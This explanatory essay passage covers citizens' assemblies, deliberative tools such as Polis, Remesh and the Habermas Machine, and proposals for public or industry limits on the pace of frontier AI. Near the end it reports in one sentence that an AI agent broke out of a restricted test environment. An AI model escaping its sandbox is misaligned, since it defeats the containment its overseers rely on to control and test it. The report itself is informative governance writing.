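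The study found that the government preferred incentives to regulation, and responded better to detailed recommendations. Some of the proposals were new to the established political debate, which is evidence that the convention did more than justify existing plans. The European Climate Foundation, which commissioned the study, had some interest in a favourable result because its head, Laurence Tubiana, had co-chaired the convention's governing committee. But the study also found that only a fifth of the proposals survived unchanged, which does not reflect well on the process.

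The French members could have asked for a referendum on their proposals but mostly chose not to. Giraudet and colleagues report that the convention and the wider public were sceptical of each other, and that members tended to see the public as a possible obstacle to a coherent plan. Members reached agreement among themselves but won no significant support outside the convention, so ministers who weakened a proposal had little reason to fear the voters.

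### East Belgium's permanent council

In Ireland and France, the government decided when to consult citizens and about what. In 2019, the parliament of Belgium's small German-speaking region, which has fewer than 80,000 inhabitants, gave citizens part of that choice by creating a permanent citizens' council of 24 people, who serve for 18 months. The council picks topics, calls separate citizens' assemblies to discuss them, and follows up on the results. Česnulaitytė notes that topics may also come from other citizens or the government.

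Members of parliament must discuss the recommendations with the assembly in public, and they and the responsible minister must explain any decision to reject one. The first assembly dealt with nursing care, and later ones with subjects such as inclusive education and housing. Luxembourg's Chamber of Deputies compared eight lasting arrangements, including Belgian models, in *Can Citizen Participation Be Institutionalised?* (2025) while considering a national one of its own.

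A standing council is harder to ignore than a group that disbands after its last meeting, because its members can keep asking what happened to the recommendations. But parliament can reject recommendations as long as it gives reasons, and it could abolish the council by passing another law. The council also serves a small community, where members may meet their minister in daily life. Less public evidence is available on how fully the region has carried out the recommendations than is available for France.

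### The European panel on democratic resilience

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, has convened citizens' panels since 2022. It asked the latest panel how to make democracies stronger and more resilient, and what the EU should do so that everyone can take part in shaping them. Missions Publiques' *European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience* describes three weekend sessions between September and November 2026, two in Brussels and one online, with interpretation in 24 languages. A committee of experts supplied information. Missions Publiques and a German partner, both working for the Commission, designed the process, facilitated the discussions and helped draft the recommendations.

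About 150 members of the European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience finished their work on 22 November and gave 23 recommendations to Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the European Commission. *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience* lists political transparency, AI, safer social media and citizens' participation among the main topics. The Commission's timeline in *How can we strengthen democracy today?* includes a stage for acting on the citizens' input from November 2026. No law requires the Commission to adopt any of the recommendations, and two weeks after the panel finished, it is too early to say what the Commission will do.

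The earlier Conference on the Future of Europe, held in 2021–22, gives some idea of how the Commission and its contractors may count success. Its 800 citizens made 178 recommendations, which Missions Publiques credits with inspiring 49 concrete proposals and more than 300 related actions. These counts do not show how much the citizens changed, because the EU may have taken some of the actions anyway.

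### How often governments act

Broader data are patchy. Another chapter of the OECD's report has implementation data for only 55 processes. In about three-quarters of these, the authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations, and in about one in ten they carried out none. Giraudet and colleagues judge the record far less favourably, concluding from research on nearly 200 mini-publics that most have had little effect.

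Both could be right. Authorities that acted on a report have more reason to keep records than those that ignored it. If none of the processes with missing data had more than half of their recommendations implemented, the share that did would be about 15% rather than 75%. Many of the OECD's cases were also local juries on planning or health, where a council may have wanted help with a choice it had to make anyway. Counting recommendations gives a new cycle path the same weight as a wealth tax, so a government can achieve a high score while rejecting every proposal that would cost it money or reduce its power.

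The OECD recommends that an authority publicly commit, before the process begins, to respond to the recommendations or act on them, and then report regularly on its progress. This would make it more embarrassing to quietly neglect the recommendations and would give researchers better data. LSE's *The impact of deliberative mini-publics* reviewed 121 articles on climate and energy mini-publics and found gaps in the research on how they affect accountability.

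Such commitments have no effect if the authority cancels the assembly before its members meet. Geneva's authorities did this in early 2026, shortly before a long-planned citizens' assembly was due to begin, according to Swissinfo's *Are citizens’ assemblies on the decline in an era of eroding democracy?* (2026).

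## How software gathers and combines the views of thousands

A citizens' assembly leaves out nearly everyone in the population it represents, which is one part of Fishkin's trilemma. But if many more people take part, they cannot all listen to one another. If ten thousand people each wrote twenty words, the result would be as long as a thick novel, and few of them would read it. Deliberative tools are software that helps many people state, discuss, compare or combine their views. They show each person a small share of what the others wrote, estimate who agrees with whom, and sometimes draft a position the participants might share.

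### How Polis maps opinion

Colin Megill and a few friends in Seattle created Polis, free software that anyone can use and modify, after the Occupy Wall Street and Arab Spring protests of 2011. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain in *Polis* how the software works. Organisers post a question and usually a few opening statements. Participants see one short statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can also write statements for others to vote on, but they cannot reply to anyone. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, argued in MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) that the lack of replies gives trolls much less reason to take part.

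The software records the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It enters 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. If a person has not seen a statement, it fills the gap with the average vote of those who have. It leaves out anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements.

With 98 statements, each person's votes are a point in 98 dimensions, too many to picture. Polis therefore uses principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the two directions in which people's votes differ most, and draws a flat map with those directions as its axes. People who vote alike appear close together. The software then sorts people into two to five groups, choosing the number that makes the groups most compact and distinct. The groups are based only on votes, so they may cut across age, income and party.

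A flat map inevitably loses information. In a consultation about the ride-hailing company Uber, the map's first axis captured 22% of the variation in votes and the second about 6%, so the map left out more than 70%. The method also always produces at least two groups, even if opinions vary gradually from one side to the other.

Participants rarely vote on everything, so the order of the statements matters. Polis picks the next statement at random, giving some statements more weight than others. One factor in the weight is 1 + 2^(3 − *n*/5), where *n* is the number of votes the statement has. This equals 9 for a new statement, 2 after 15 votes, and almost 1 after 50. Polis squares the whole weight, so a new statement is about 81 times as likely to come up as an otherwise similar old one. Other factors favour statements that help to place people on the map and those that many people have agreed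 with. Polis may therefore start showing an unpopular idea less often before most participants have seen it.

### A score that rewards agreement across groups

If Polis ranked statements by total support, the largest group would decide which came first. Instead, it estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree, then multiplies the estimates together. For each group, the estimate is

(agreeing votes + 1) / (votes + 2).

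The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that the added 1 and 2 set the estimate to one half when nobody has voted and prevent division by zero.

Suppose 100 people vote on two statements, and the software has sorted them into groups of 80 and 20.

| | Agree in the group of 80 | Agree in the group of 20 | Agree overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 76 | 4 | 80% | 77/82 × 5/22 = 0.21 |
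| Statement Y | 56 | 15 | 71% | 57/82 × 16/22 = 0.51 |

Statement X is more popular, but Y scores much higher because both groups support it. X scores lower than a statement nobody has voted on, which would get ½ × ½, or 0.25. Scores from different consultations are not comparable, because multiplying across more groups lowers them. A statement with 70% support in every group scores about 0.49 with two groups and 0.17 with five.

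This scoring gives a small, united group nearly a veto, as The Computational Democracy Project intends. The result also depends on how the software draws the groups. Suppose it had put the same 100 people into two groups of 50, each with ten members of the original minority. If the minority's votes were split evenly between the groups, X would score about 0.62 and Y about 0.49, so X would win without anyone changing their vote.

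Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, criticise Polis for relying on a single division into groups. People who disagree about Uber may divide quite differently over taxes. They also show that when groups differ in size, a statement can, oddly, score higher if its support is uneven. Suppose 60 people support a statement, across groups of 70 and 30. If 60% of each group supports it, the score is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If all 30 members of the small group support it but only 30 of the large one do, the score rises to 1 × 0.43 = 0.43. (These figures leave out the added 1 and 2.) Konya's company, Remesh, judges a statement by its support in the least supportive group, which would favour the even split.

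Blair and colleagues propose dividing the participants by their votes on each of the other statements in turn. To score a statement about insurance, the software would measure how well that statement unites people who disagree about fares, then people who disagree about safety, and so on, and average the results. In tests on real votes, their measures were much less sensitive to missing votes than Polis's. But the average still depends on which statements people write. If ten statements made almost the same complaint about fares, that disagreement would count ten times.

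### Taiwan and the Uber rules

In 2014, students and activists in Taiwan occupied government buildings for more than three weeks to stop a trade agreement with China. After these protests, known as the Sunflower Movement, the government invited some of the activists to build a better way to communicate with young people. A community of volunteer programmers called g0v (pronounced "gov zero") created vTaiwan in 2015. vTaiwan's organisers explained an issue to the public, gathered views with Polis, held face-to-face talks and then helped officials draft rules.

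Uber had arrived in 2013, and taxi drivers strongly opposed it. The organisers invited both sides and advertised on Facebook to reach men and women from different regions. Nearly 2,000 people took part, but only about 100 wrote statements. Moderators removed about half of the nearly 200 statements as unclear, irrelevant or repetitive. The final analysis covered 98 statements and 1,238 people.

The participants fell into two groups, and MIT Technology Review reports that Uber's opponents outnumbered its supporters by about two to one. The groups disagreed about whether existing rules for Uber were strict enough, but both wanted fair regulation and liability insurance. Opponents rejected the claim that taxi drivers had bad manners but accepted that taxi services could improve. Small and colleagues make a good case that a poll with fixed questions would have missed much of this, because the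 participants came up with the wording that united people.

Seven statements eventually won almost universal approval. One was that the government should "set up a fair regulatory regime", which is easy to support because each side can define fairness differently. Others were more specific, such as that drivers should be allowed to work for several fleets. Tang took the statements into talks with Uber, taxi drivers and experts. According to Hung (2020), the government adopted most of the recommendations. Taxis no longer had to be yellow, standard fares applied to all passengers, and taxis working through an app could pick up only people who had booked through it.

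The process gave officials a way out of a deadlock, but the new rules did not end the conflict. Uber suspended its service in February 2017 after the government sharply raised its fines, and returned two months later, working with licensed car-rental companies.

### What happened to later recommendations

The next well-known case began in March 2016, when about 450 people used vTaiwan to discuss online sales of alcohol. Officials, merchants and child-protection groups had argued about this for four years. Within weeks the participants agreed that a few approved companies could sell alcohol online if customers paid by credit card and collected it from convenience stores, where staff could check their age. The government put these ideas into a bill. Then a new president, Tsai Ing-wen, took office and withdrew all bills awaiting parliament's approval, and this one never became law.

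By August 2018, vTaiwan's website listed 26 cases, 80% of which, according to the site, had led to "decisive government action". That phrase could cover anything from a new law to a draft that parliament never passed. Some discussions did affect the law, including one that led to an act allowing small experiments with financial technology. But the government had no duty to follow the results, and Jason Hsu, a legislator who had helped start vTaiwan, called it "a tiger without teeth".

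The government also chose the subjects. Tsai's administration used vTaiwan only for questions about the digital economy, reasoning that people interested in those would be comfortable online. Chia-liang Kao, a co-founder of g0v, argued that the government could also have used it for pensions and labour law, two of the most contentious issues of the time. Consulting people about pensions is riskier for a government than consulting them about taxi apps, because it might commit the government to a policy it does not want.

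A government-run platform called Join reached many more people, with nearly five million users by 2018 in a country of 23 million. If an agency agrees to take part and a petition gets more than 5,000 signatures, the agency must answer it point by point. More than 10,000 people voted in a discussion of whether to punish drunk driving, sexual assault and child abuse by caning. They began in three camps, one of which thought caning was too mild. The statements all three camps agreed on were about prevention, and officials went on to consider alcohol locks for cars. The result was constructive, but it didn't settle whether to use caning.

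vTaiwan itself now has no direct government support. People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* describes five to seven active volunteers who run events with an average of about 50 participants. They have contributed to consultations on AI and fraud laws, but have no figures on how many policies their work has changed.

### The claim about trust in government

Supporters of digital democracy often say that this work raised trust in Taiwan's government from under 10% to over 70%. The claim goes back to Tang, but the numbers are approval ratings for two different presidents. In one account, Tang compares Ma Ying-jeou's 9% approval in 2014 with Tsai's rating of over 70% in 2020, and partly credits g0v's help during the pandemic for the increase. Elsewhere, Tang presents the same figures as trust in the government. Presidential approval and trust in government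 are different measures, because someone can dislike a president and still trust the courts or the tax office.

The timing also fits poorly, because Tang says that trust was still only 20% in 2018, when vTaiwan had already finished its best-known cases. Most of the rise therefore came in the next two years. *Opinion polling on the Tsai Ing-wen presidency* attributes Tsai's recovery first to the crisis in Hong Kong, which made many Taiwanese more worried about China, and then to the government's success against Covid-19. About 200,000 people had taken part in vTaiwan by 2018, less than 1% of the population, so it could hardly have raised national approval by 60 points on its own.

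The claim may still be partly true. Brookings' *Taiwan’s unlikely path to public trust provides lessons for the US* argues that the success of Taiwan's pandemic response had roots in earlier years. The epidemic command centre ran a free telephone line for complaints and suggestions, and Tang credits such openness for the centre's approval rating of over 90%. But nobody can separate the effect of openness from that of keeping people alive without lockdowns. Approval ratings have also fallen since. In May 2026 TVBS News put President Lai Ching-te's at 38%, and linked its recent rise to a booming stock market. A better test would be to ask the same people about their trust in government before and after a consultation, and compare their answers with those of similar people who did not take part.

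### Public projects in the United States

One of the largest local tests of Polis took place in Bowling Green, Kentucky. In early 2025 the surrounding county asked residents what they wanted for the area over the next 25 years. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, supplied AI that sorted and summarised the results. In about a month, nearly 8,000 people, equal to roughly a tenth of the city's population, cast about a million votes on some 4,000 statements. The average participant voted on about 125 statements, or 3% of the total.

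More than half of the statements won at least 80% agreement, which suggests that people who vote for different parties may want similar things from their town. But agreeing was easy, since nobody had to say what they would give up for a new park or more doctors. Small and colleagues acknowledge that Polis is poor at ranking priorities, which is most of what a council does when it sets a budget. The participants had also chosen to take part, and the results did not bind officials.

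Jigsaw then worked with the Napolitan Institute, a polling organisation, on a national project called We the People. It sought participants from all 435 congressional districts to discuss freedom and equality. Recruiting in every district makes it less likely that one region or party will dominate. But the subject was so broad that no particular decision depended on the answers, which makes the project's influence very hard to judge.

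California's state government launched its own programme, Engaged California, in 2025. The state first used it to ask how to rebuild after that year's fires in Los Angeles, and later to ask state employees how to make government more efficient. Officials could again reject what people suggested. Weinberg also describes how Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long written responses about a disputed piece of land, far more than a small city's staff could have studied closely.

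Weinberg warns that AI summaries of this kind often make people sound more united than they are, and can lose rare concerns. If 200 of 10,000 comments on a transport plan are about one immigrant neighbourhood, a summary might fold them into a general category such as "community impact". Volunteers at vTaiwan saw a related problem when they used AI to make participants' comments more polite. The AI changed a Chinese word that can mean a driver, or someone who collects money for fraudsters, into "basic labor of the fraud gangsters". The volunteers now ask participants to vote on whether summaries are accurate, which is a sensible check as long as people remember what they said.

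### Collective dialogues

Polis consultations usually last weeks, but Remesh lets a moderator hold a live exchange with a large group in about an hour. Konya and colleagues describe how the moderator asks an open question and each participant types one answer. Participants then say whether they agree with a random selection of other people's answers, and choose between pairs of them. A language model uses these votes to predict the ones participants didn't cast. Within minutes the moderator can see which answers have support in every group, and can ask a follow-up question. A typical session has about 30 such rounds.

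The speed lets a moderator follow up on an unexpected answer, which a fixed questionnaire doesn't allow. But the reported level of agreement is partly a forecast. In a session with 1,000 people, nobody could judge the other 999 answers, so the model predicts most of the votes behind each percentage.

The United Nations used Remesh in Libya in 2020, during talks to end nearly a decade of fighting. The UN envoy Stephanie Williams held dialogues with Libyans from both sides while five military leaders from each negotiated. The leaders agreed to a ceasefire a week after the first dialogue. The dialogues may have shown them that the public would support a deal, but the talks were already under way, so the timing is weak evidence that Remesh contributed. The UN has since used the software more than 50 times, in countries including Yemen, Iraq and Bolivia.

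### The Habermas Machine

Polis and Remesh select from statements that participants wrote, so they can miss a compromise that nobody thought of, whereas an AI mediator can write one. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind built such a system and described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who stressed the role of communication in reaching agreement.

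Up to five people each write a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts a number of possible group statements, for instance 32. A second model predicts from each person's paragraph how that person would rank the drafts. The system uses these rankings to run a simulated election and shows the group the winner or a few of the leading drafts. The participants rank what they see and write criticisms. The system uses these to revise the statements, and the participants vote again. One question takes about 15 minutes.

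The simulated election uses the Schulze method, which can find a winner even when majority preferences run in a circle. Suppose nine people rank three drafts. Four rank them A, B, C; three rank them C, A, B; and two rank them B, C, A. A beats B by 7 votes to 2, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4. The Schulze method links these victories into chains, each as strong as its weakest victory. The chain from A through B to C has a strength of 6, while C's direct victory over A has a strength of 5, so A finishes ahead of C. A also finishes ahead of B, so it wins.

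If the first model had never written draft B, C would have beaten A by 5 to 4. Every voting rule covered by Arrow's theorem has some flaw, and under the Schulze method the choice between two drafts can depend on a third. The model that writes the drafts therefore has some influence over the result, even if the predicted votes are accurate.

In the experiments, 5,734 people took part. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance, and rated the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less biased. The human mediators were other participants, not professionals. Perhaps more importantly, the machine took seconds, while people took several minutes. Groups were less divided after using it, and a further test with a representative British sample gave similar results.

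In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers assess the system's prospects and report that the simulated election contributed most to its success. The election's predictions came from a fairly small, old model that the team had trained on real participants' rankings, and it did better than a much larger general-purpose model. The training data came from 2,110 people in Britain, too few of them over 65. The system might predict less accurately for people who use non-standard English, making their simulated votes less likely to reflect what they want.

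The first statements weighted majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones gave minority views more than their share. Some people would welcome this as protection for minorities, while others would see it as bias. Tessler and colleagues point out that designers could adjust the voting rule in either direction, so the choice is political as well as technical.

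It is also unclear whether the method works beyond small groups. A single statement for thousands of people might be so bland that it is almost meaningless. The researchers suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding a common statement at each table, and then combining the statements in two further stages. People could check the result at each stage. But if 100 of the 1,000 held an unusual view and sat one to a table, every table's statement might leave that view out, so it would never reach the next stage.

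Participants never talk to each other in this process, so they may write more honestly but have less chance to build trust than the members of an assembly. An AI facilitator that guides a live discussion would avoid this drawback. The researchers do not know whether people would be as cooperative when a real decision was at stake, since someone with a lot to lose might exaggerate to pull the group statement towards their side.

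### Several statements instead of one

A single statement may hide real disagreement. In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), Sara Fish and colleagues instead use language models to write a short list of statements. They prove that the list represents people proportionally, provided the models write well and predict people's ratings accurately.

Suppose 100 people will be represented by five statements, each standing for 20 of them. If any 20 people would all rate some possible statement at or above a given level, the method guarantees that at least one of them gets a statement he or she rates at or above that level. In the earlier example with groups of 80 and 20, the smaller group could get a statement of its own, even if everyone in the larger group rejected it. A council would learn more about the disagreement this way, but would still have to settle it.

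### AI representatives

All these tools still need people to read, write and vote. On *Habermolt*, an experimental website, an AI agent takes part on each user's behalf. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. It then joins discussions on its own, where it writes an opinion, ranks possible group statements and sometimes proposes one. The site uses the Schulze method to pick the winning statement from these rankings. Users can correct anything their agent has written, and a weekly email asks them to check one of its actions.

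By May 2026 the site's 159 agents had written most of its 2,404 opinions, across 140 discussions. Agents wrote more similar opinions when they worked from their notes alone than when they had interviewed the user about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues suspect that the similarity came from the underlying models' own tendencies. The comparison is tentative, because only 33 of the opinions came from interviews on the topic, and users who complete an interview may already have more unusual views.

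The researchers also compared ten ways of producing a group statement. The site's method was the most representative but produced vague statements. A single request to a language model to "be specific" produced the most practical statements, but the agents were less likely to recognise them as their own. Other language models did the judging, so these results are AI estimates of what would represent the users, who might disagree.

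Only 8 of the 91 people whose agents ran on the site had ever revised an opinion. Many of the others probably never looked, though some may have been satisfied. Corrections applied only to future discussions, so a user whose agent had misrepresented them in twenty past discussions would have to find and fix each one by hand.

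## Public deliberation about AI itself

AI companies have tried several of these methods, asking members of the public how their chatbots should behave. Some researchers now want citizens to judge how fast the companies should build more powerful models.

### What the companies have asked

Anthropic trains its model Claude partly with a constitution, a written set of principles that the model uses to judge its own answers. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 American adults what those principles should be. The participants used Polis to vote on rules and propose their own, producing more than 1,100 statements and 38,000 votes. The organisers discarded the rules that divided people, merged duplicates and rewrote the result as a constitution.

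About half of the ideas in the public's list of principles also appeared in the list that Anthropic's staff had written. The public put more weight on balanced information and on the needs of people with disabilities. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Saffron Huang and colleagues report that a model trained on the public's list was about as capable as one trained on the company's, and less biased on all nine kinds of social bias they tested. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore takes this as evidence that public input can improve a model as well as make it more legitimate. But Anthropic's staff might have got the same improvement by adding more principles about fairness to their own list.

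The experimental model never replaced Claude, but when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it had added a principle from the exercise about respecting the rights of people with disabilities. This was a small but real change to a deployed model. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution, which a small internal team had written with help from Claude and a few outside experts. Landemore objects that the team left out the public, even though Anthropic had already shown that it could reach many people. In one week of 2025, its AI interviewer asked nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for, but did not give them a draft constitution to accept or reject.

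OpenAI began by paying others to develop methods for public deliberation. In 2023 its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba told Audrey Tang that the company was considering how far a broader group of people could settle AI policy, according to a transcript from Taiwan's digital ministry. That year OpenAI chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and gave each $100,000. OpenAI set the general subject, how AI should behave within the law, and the teams chose particular cases. One team, led by Konya, had Americans write policies on matters such as medical advice. The grants produced prototypes rather than rules for ChatGPT. Landemore, who advised the programme, writes that it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support.

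A later exercise did affect OpenAI's rules. In August 2025 the company compared its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, with the views of more than 1,000 people from several countries. Participants ranked possible answers to sensitive requests that OpenAI had written. Their preferences mostly matched the document. Where they differed, OpenAI changed some of the wording and kept its position on other points. The participants never discussed the requests with one another, so the exercise was closer to a careful survey than to a deliberation.

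In 2022 Meta ran a forum with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, in which nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries discussed harassment in virtual reality in small online groups. In two more forums, in 2023 and 2024, more than 1,000 people each time discussed generative AI, including how open chatbots should be with users and how long companies should keep their data. Meta chose the topics. Landemore considers the forums proof that deliberation can work on a large scale, but she cites no product or policy that Meta changed because of them. In 2025 Cohere, Oracle and PayPal joined Meta and the Stanford lab in announcing a forum on AI agents. Sharing a forum spreads the cost but makes it harder to say which company to hold responsible for ignoring the result.

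None of these companies asked people whether it should build a more powerful model at all, or who should profit from it. This is unsurprising, since companies rarely put their own plans to a public vote. But it means that even if they had fully complied with the results, the distribution of power over AI would hardly have changed.

### A global assembly on the pace of AI

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement urging the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. Anthropic endorsed it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress and promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access to the company's systems that employees have. Sam Altman of OpenAI made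 the same promise within hours.

Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argue that the companies still cannot simply agree to slow down, because each company fears its competitors and the American and Chinese governments fear each other. The second problem makes the first worse, because American companies and officials cite China when they oppose binding rules. The essay recommends a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. Landemore, Sorota and Tang had already argued for a global assembly on AI in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023).

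Their argument relies on the stag hunt, a problem in game theory named after a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any of them could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and the others would then go hungry. Everyone prefers the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he doubts that the rest will stay. Here the stag represents progress slow enough to be safe, and the hare represents the lead that one company or country could gain by racing.

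Suppose a company gets 10 if it and its rival both slow down, 0 if it slows down alone, and 6 if it races, whatever the rival does. It should slow down if it thinks the rival is more than 60% likely to do the same. With five companies, each needs all four others to slow down. If their decisions are independent, each of the four must be at least 88% likely to do so, because 0.88 to the fourth power is about 0.6. Enough trust for a slowdown is therefore harder to establish as more companies reach the frontier.

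If racing against a rival that had slowed down were instead worth 12, the company would race even if it were certain that the rival would slow down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance does not solve it. Somebody would have to penalise the company for racing or convince it that winning was worth less than it thought.

Landemore and Tang believe that the AI race is a stag hunt because a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. Whether it is one depends on how dangerous the leader thinks the technology is. A government that expects superintelligence to be controllable and to give its owner a lasting advantage has the preferences of a player in a prisoner's dilemma.

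### What citizens would add to independent evaluators

If the race is a stag hunt, each side needs good evidence that the others are holding back. Evaluators could provide some of it by checking what a company is training. But the companies would hire these evaluators and set the risk thresholds they apply. Landemore and Tang think this arrangement cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. They say assurance also requires a witness all parties find credible.

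Few members of a citizens' assembly chosen by lottery would own shares in an AI company or hold government office. But they could not see for themselves what was happening in a data centre, so they would depend on the evaluators' reports like everyone else. Rival states have also created trusted inspectors without a citizens' assembly. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, answers to a board of governments that includes the United States, Russia and China.

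Citizens have a stronger claim to judge how much risk is acceptable. An August 2026 essay, *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, argues that assemblies are exceptionally well suited to this, partly because members can take their time and do not have to diagnose a technical emergency. An engineer can estimate the chance that a model will escape human control, but has no special authority to decide whether a 1% chance is worth accepting for faster medical research.

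The assembly might not choose to slow down. If it had 150 members in proportion to population, about 55 would come from India and Africa. Landemore herself notes that people there put economic development first more often than Westerners, who tend to emphasise precaution. Members from countries with few doctors might decide that faster progress was worth the danger. If the organisers had hoped for a slowdown, that preference would seriously test the assembly's independence.

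### Whether states or companies would listen

The American government already knows that many of its citizens want slower AI progress, and it has rejected the idea. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes President Trump's explanation that "whoever wins AI, wins". Trump evidently sees the race as something like a prisoner's dilemma. An assembly of 150 people could give a more considered judgment than a poll, but only about six of them would be American, so a president who has resisted his own voters on this subject could easily dismiss it.

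About 26 of the assembly's members would come from China. The Chinese government might refuse to let organisers hold a lottery there, or might choose the members itself. Even if it did neither, a Chinese participant could not safely criticise government policy in front of the world. The American government would have a good reason to doubt the assembly's independence, which was supposed to make it a credible witness.

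In 2021, a global assembly of a hundred people chosen by lottery discussed the climate crisis and presented a declaration at the UN summit in Glasgow. It showed that such a group could meet online, with interpreters, but no government had promised to act on its conclusions. A permanent Global Citizens' Assembly followed in September 2024, with support from countries including Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu, according to Tech Policy Press' *Could a global citizens assembly rebalance the nationalist AI arms race*. None of these three countries has a leading AI company. The article also says that few experiments in citizen deliberation on AI have had a strategy suited to the rivalry between states.

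Landemore proposes a plan for a global constitution for AI in her August essay. AI companies would first use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people and draft a text within months. People would then revise it through online discussions with each other, and local, national and global assemblies could later ratify or replace it. The constitution would have the same kind of force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court can enforce the declaration, but violating it does some damage to a government's reputation. Countries that refused to take part might also lose access to joint safety research or to favourable deals on chips and computing power.

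The last of these would be a serious penalty for a country that needed to buy chips, but much weaker against the United States, whose companies design most AI chips and own most of the world's computing power. Taiwan and the Netherlands could put pressure on American companies by restricting chips and chipmaking machines, but both have strong reasons not to antagonise the US government. Reputation also works slowly. Landemore expects the constitution to gain authority over decades, but she starts with chatbots because she thinks there may not be that much time.

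Companies have more reason than governments to listen to an assembly, because an outside limit would keep a cautious company from falling behind its competitors, provided they obeyed it too. Statements by the companies' employees and chief executives suggest that some of the companies would welcome such a limit. But no company has promised to accept an assembly's decision, and a company could support the idea without giving up much while it waited for everyone else to agree.

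### Limits that the companies would set

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a company would have to show it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

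To measure progress they favour perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward a week earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. If a model gives a probability of 1/4 to each word that actually comes next, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words. For a passage of *n* words, it is

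(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*),

where each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct word. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum score.

Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, has the advantage of being a single number that several companies could calculate on the same text. But a model can be good at many tasks for reasons that perplexity does not capture. A limit on perplexity alone might also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error on tasks. A company could then stay within the limit while its models became much better at hacking or research.

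Altman and Brockman say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but they do not say where it should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen to a company that did not. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. A limit that rises when safeguards improve could still stop a company whose safeguards were poor, but someone outside the company would have to judge those safeguards. There is some evidence that OpenAI is willing to delay its work for safety. Constantin reports that OpenAI, by its own account, paused work on its strongest models in September because an AI agent had broken out of a restricted test environment.

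Under this plan the companies would negotiate the limits, whereas Landemore and Tang want people chosen by lottery to judge what is safe enough. The companies have the advantage of being few and understanding the models, but The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* described in October how difficult it would be to get all the leading developers to agree. The companies also have billions of dollars at stake in deciding what is safe enough. Austin (2026) argues in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that any way of governing AI must be representative, transparent and accountable. Companies could make their agreement transparent by publishing it, but nobody outside them could vote the negotiators out.

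Altman and Brockman write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. In 2023, they and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, also wrote that people should set the limits and goals of such systems democratically, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. Three years later, they still have not proposed a procedure for society to make these decisions. An assembly could decide how much risk is acceptable, and technical experts could work out which measurements correspond to that level.

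A limit might spread power more widely even if companies chose it themselves. The leading company would reach it first and have to wait, giving the others time to catch up. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman credit competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power. A limit could preserve that competition, but only if it covered the models that companies keep for internal use and any that governments build in secret. It would not stop five equally capable companies from deciding important questions together.

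### The UN and national governments

Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign by another group of organisations, wants citizens to have a regular place in international discussions of AI. It published a white paper in July 2026, around the time of the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The dialogue is a forum for governments and others to discuss AI, and it cannot make binding rules. The campaign wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to be at the centre of such talks, and it wants communities to hear from everyone affected before they make decisions about AI. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, and Missions Publiques, which runs citizens' panels.

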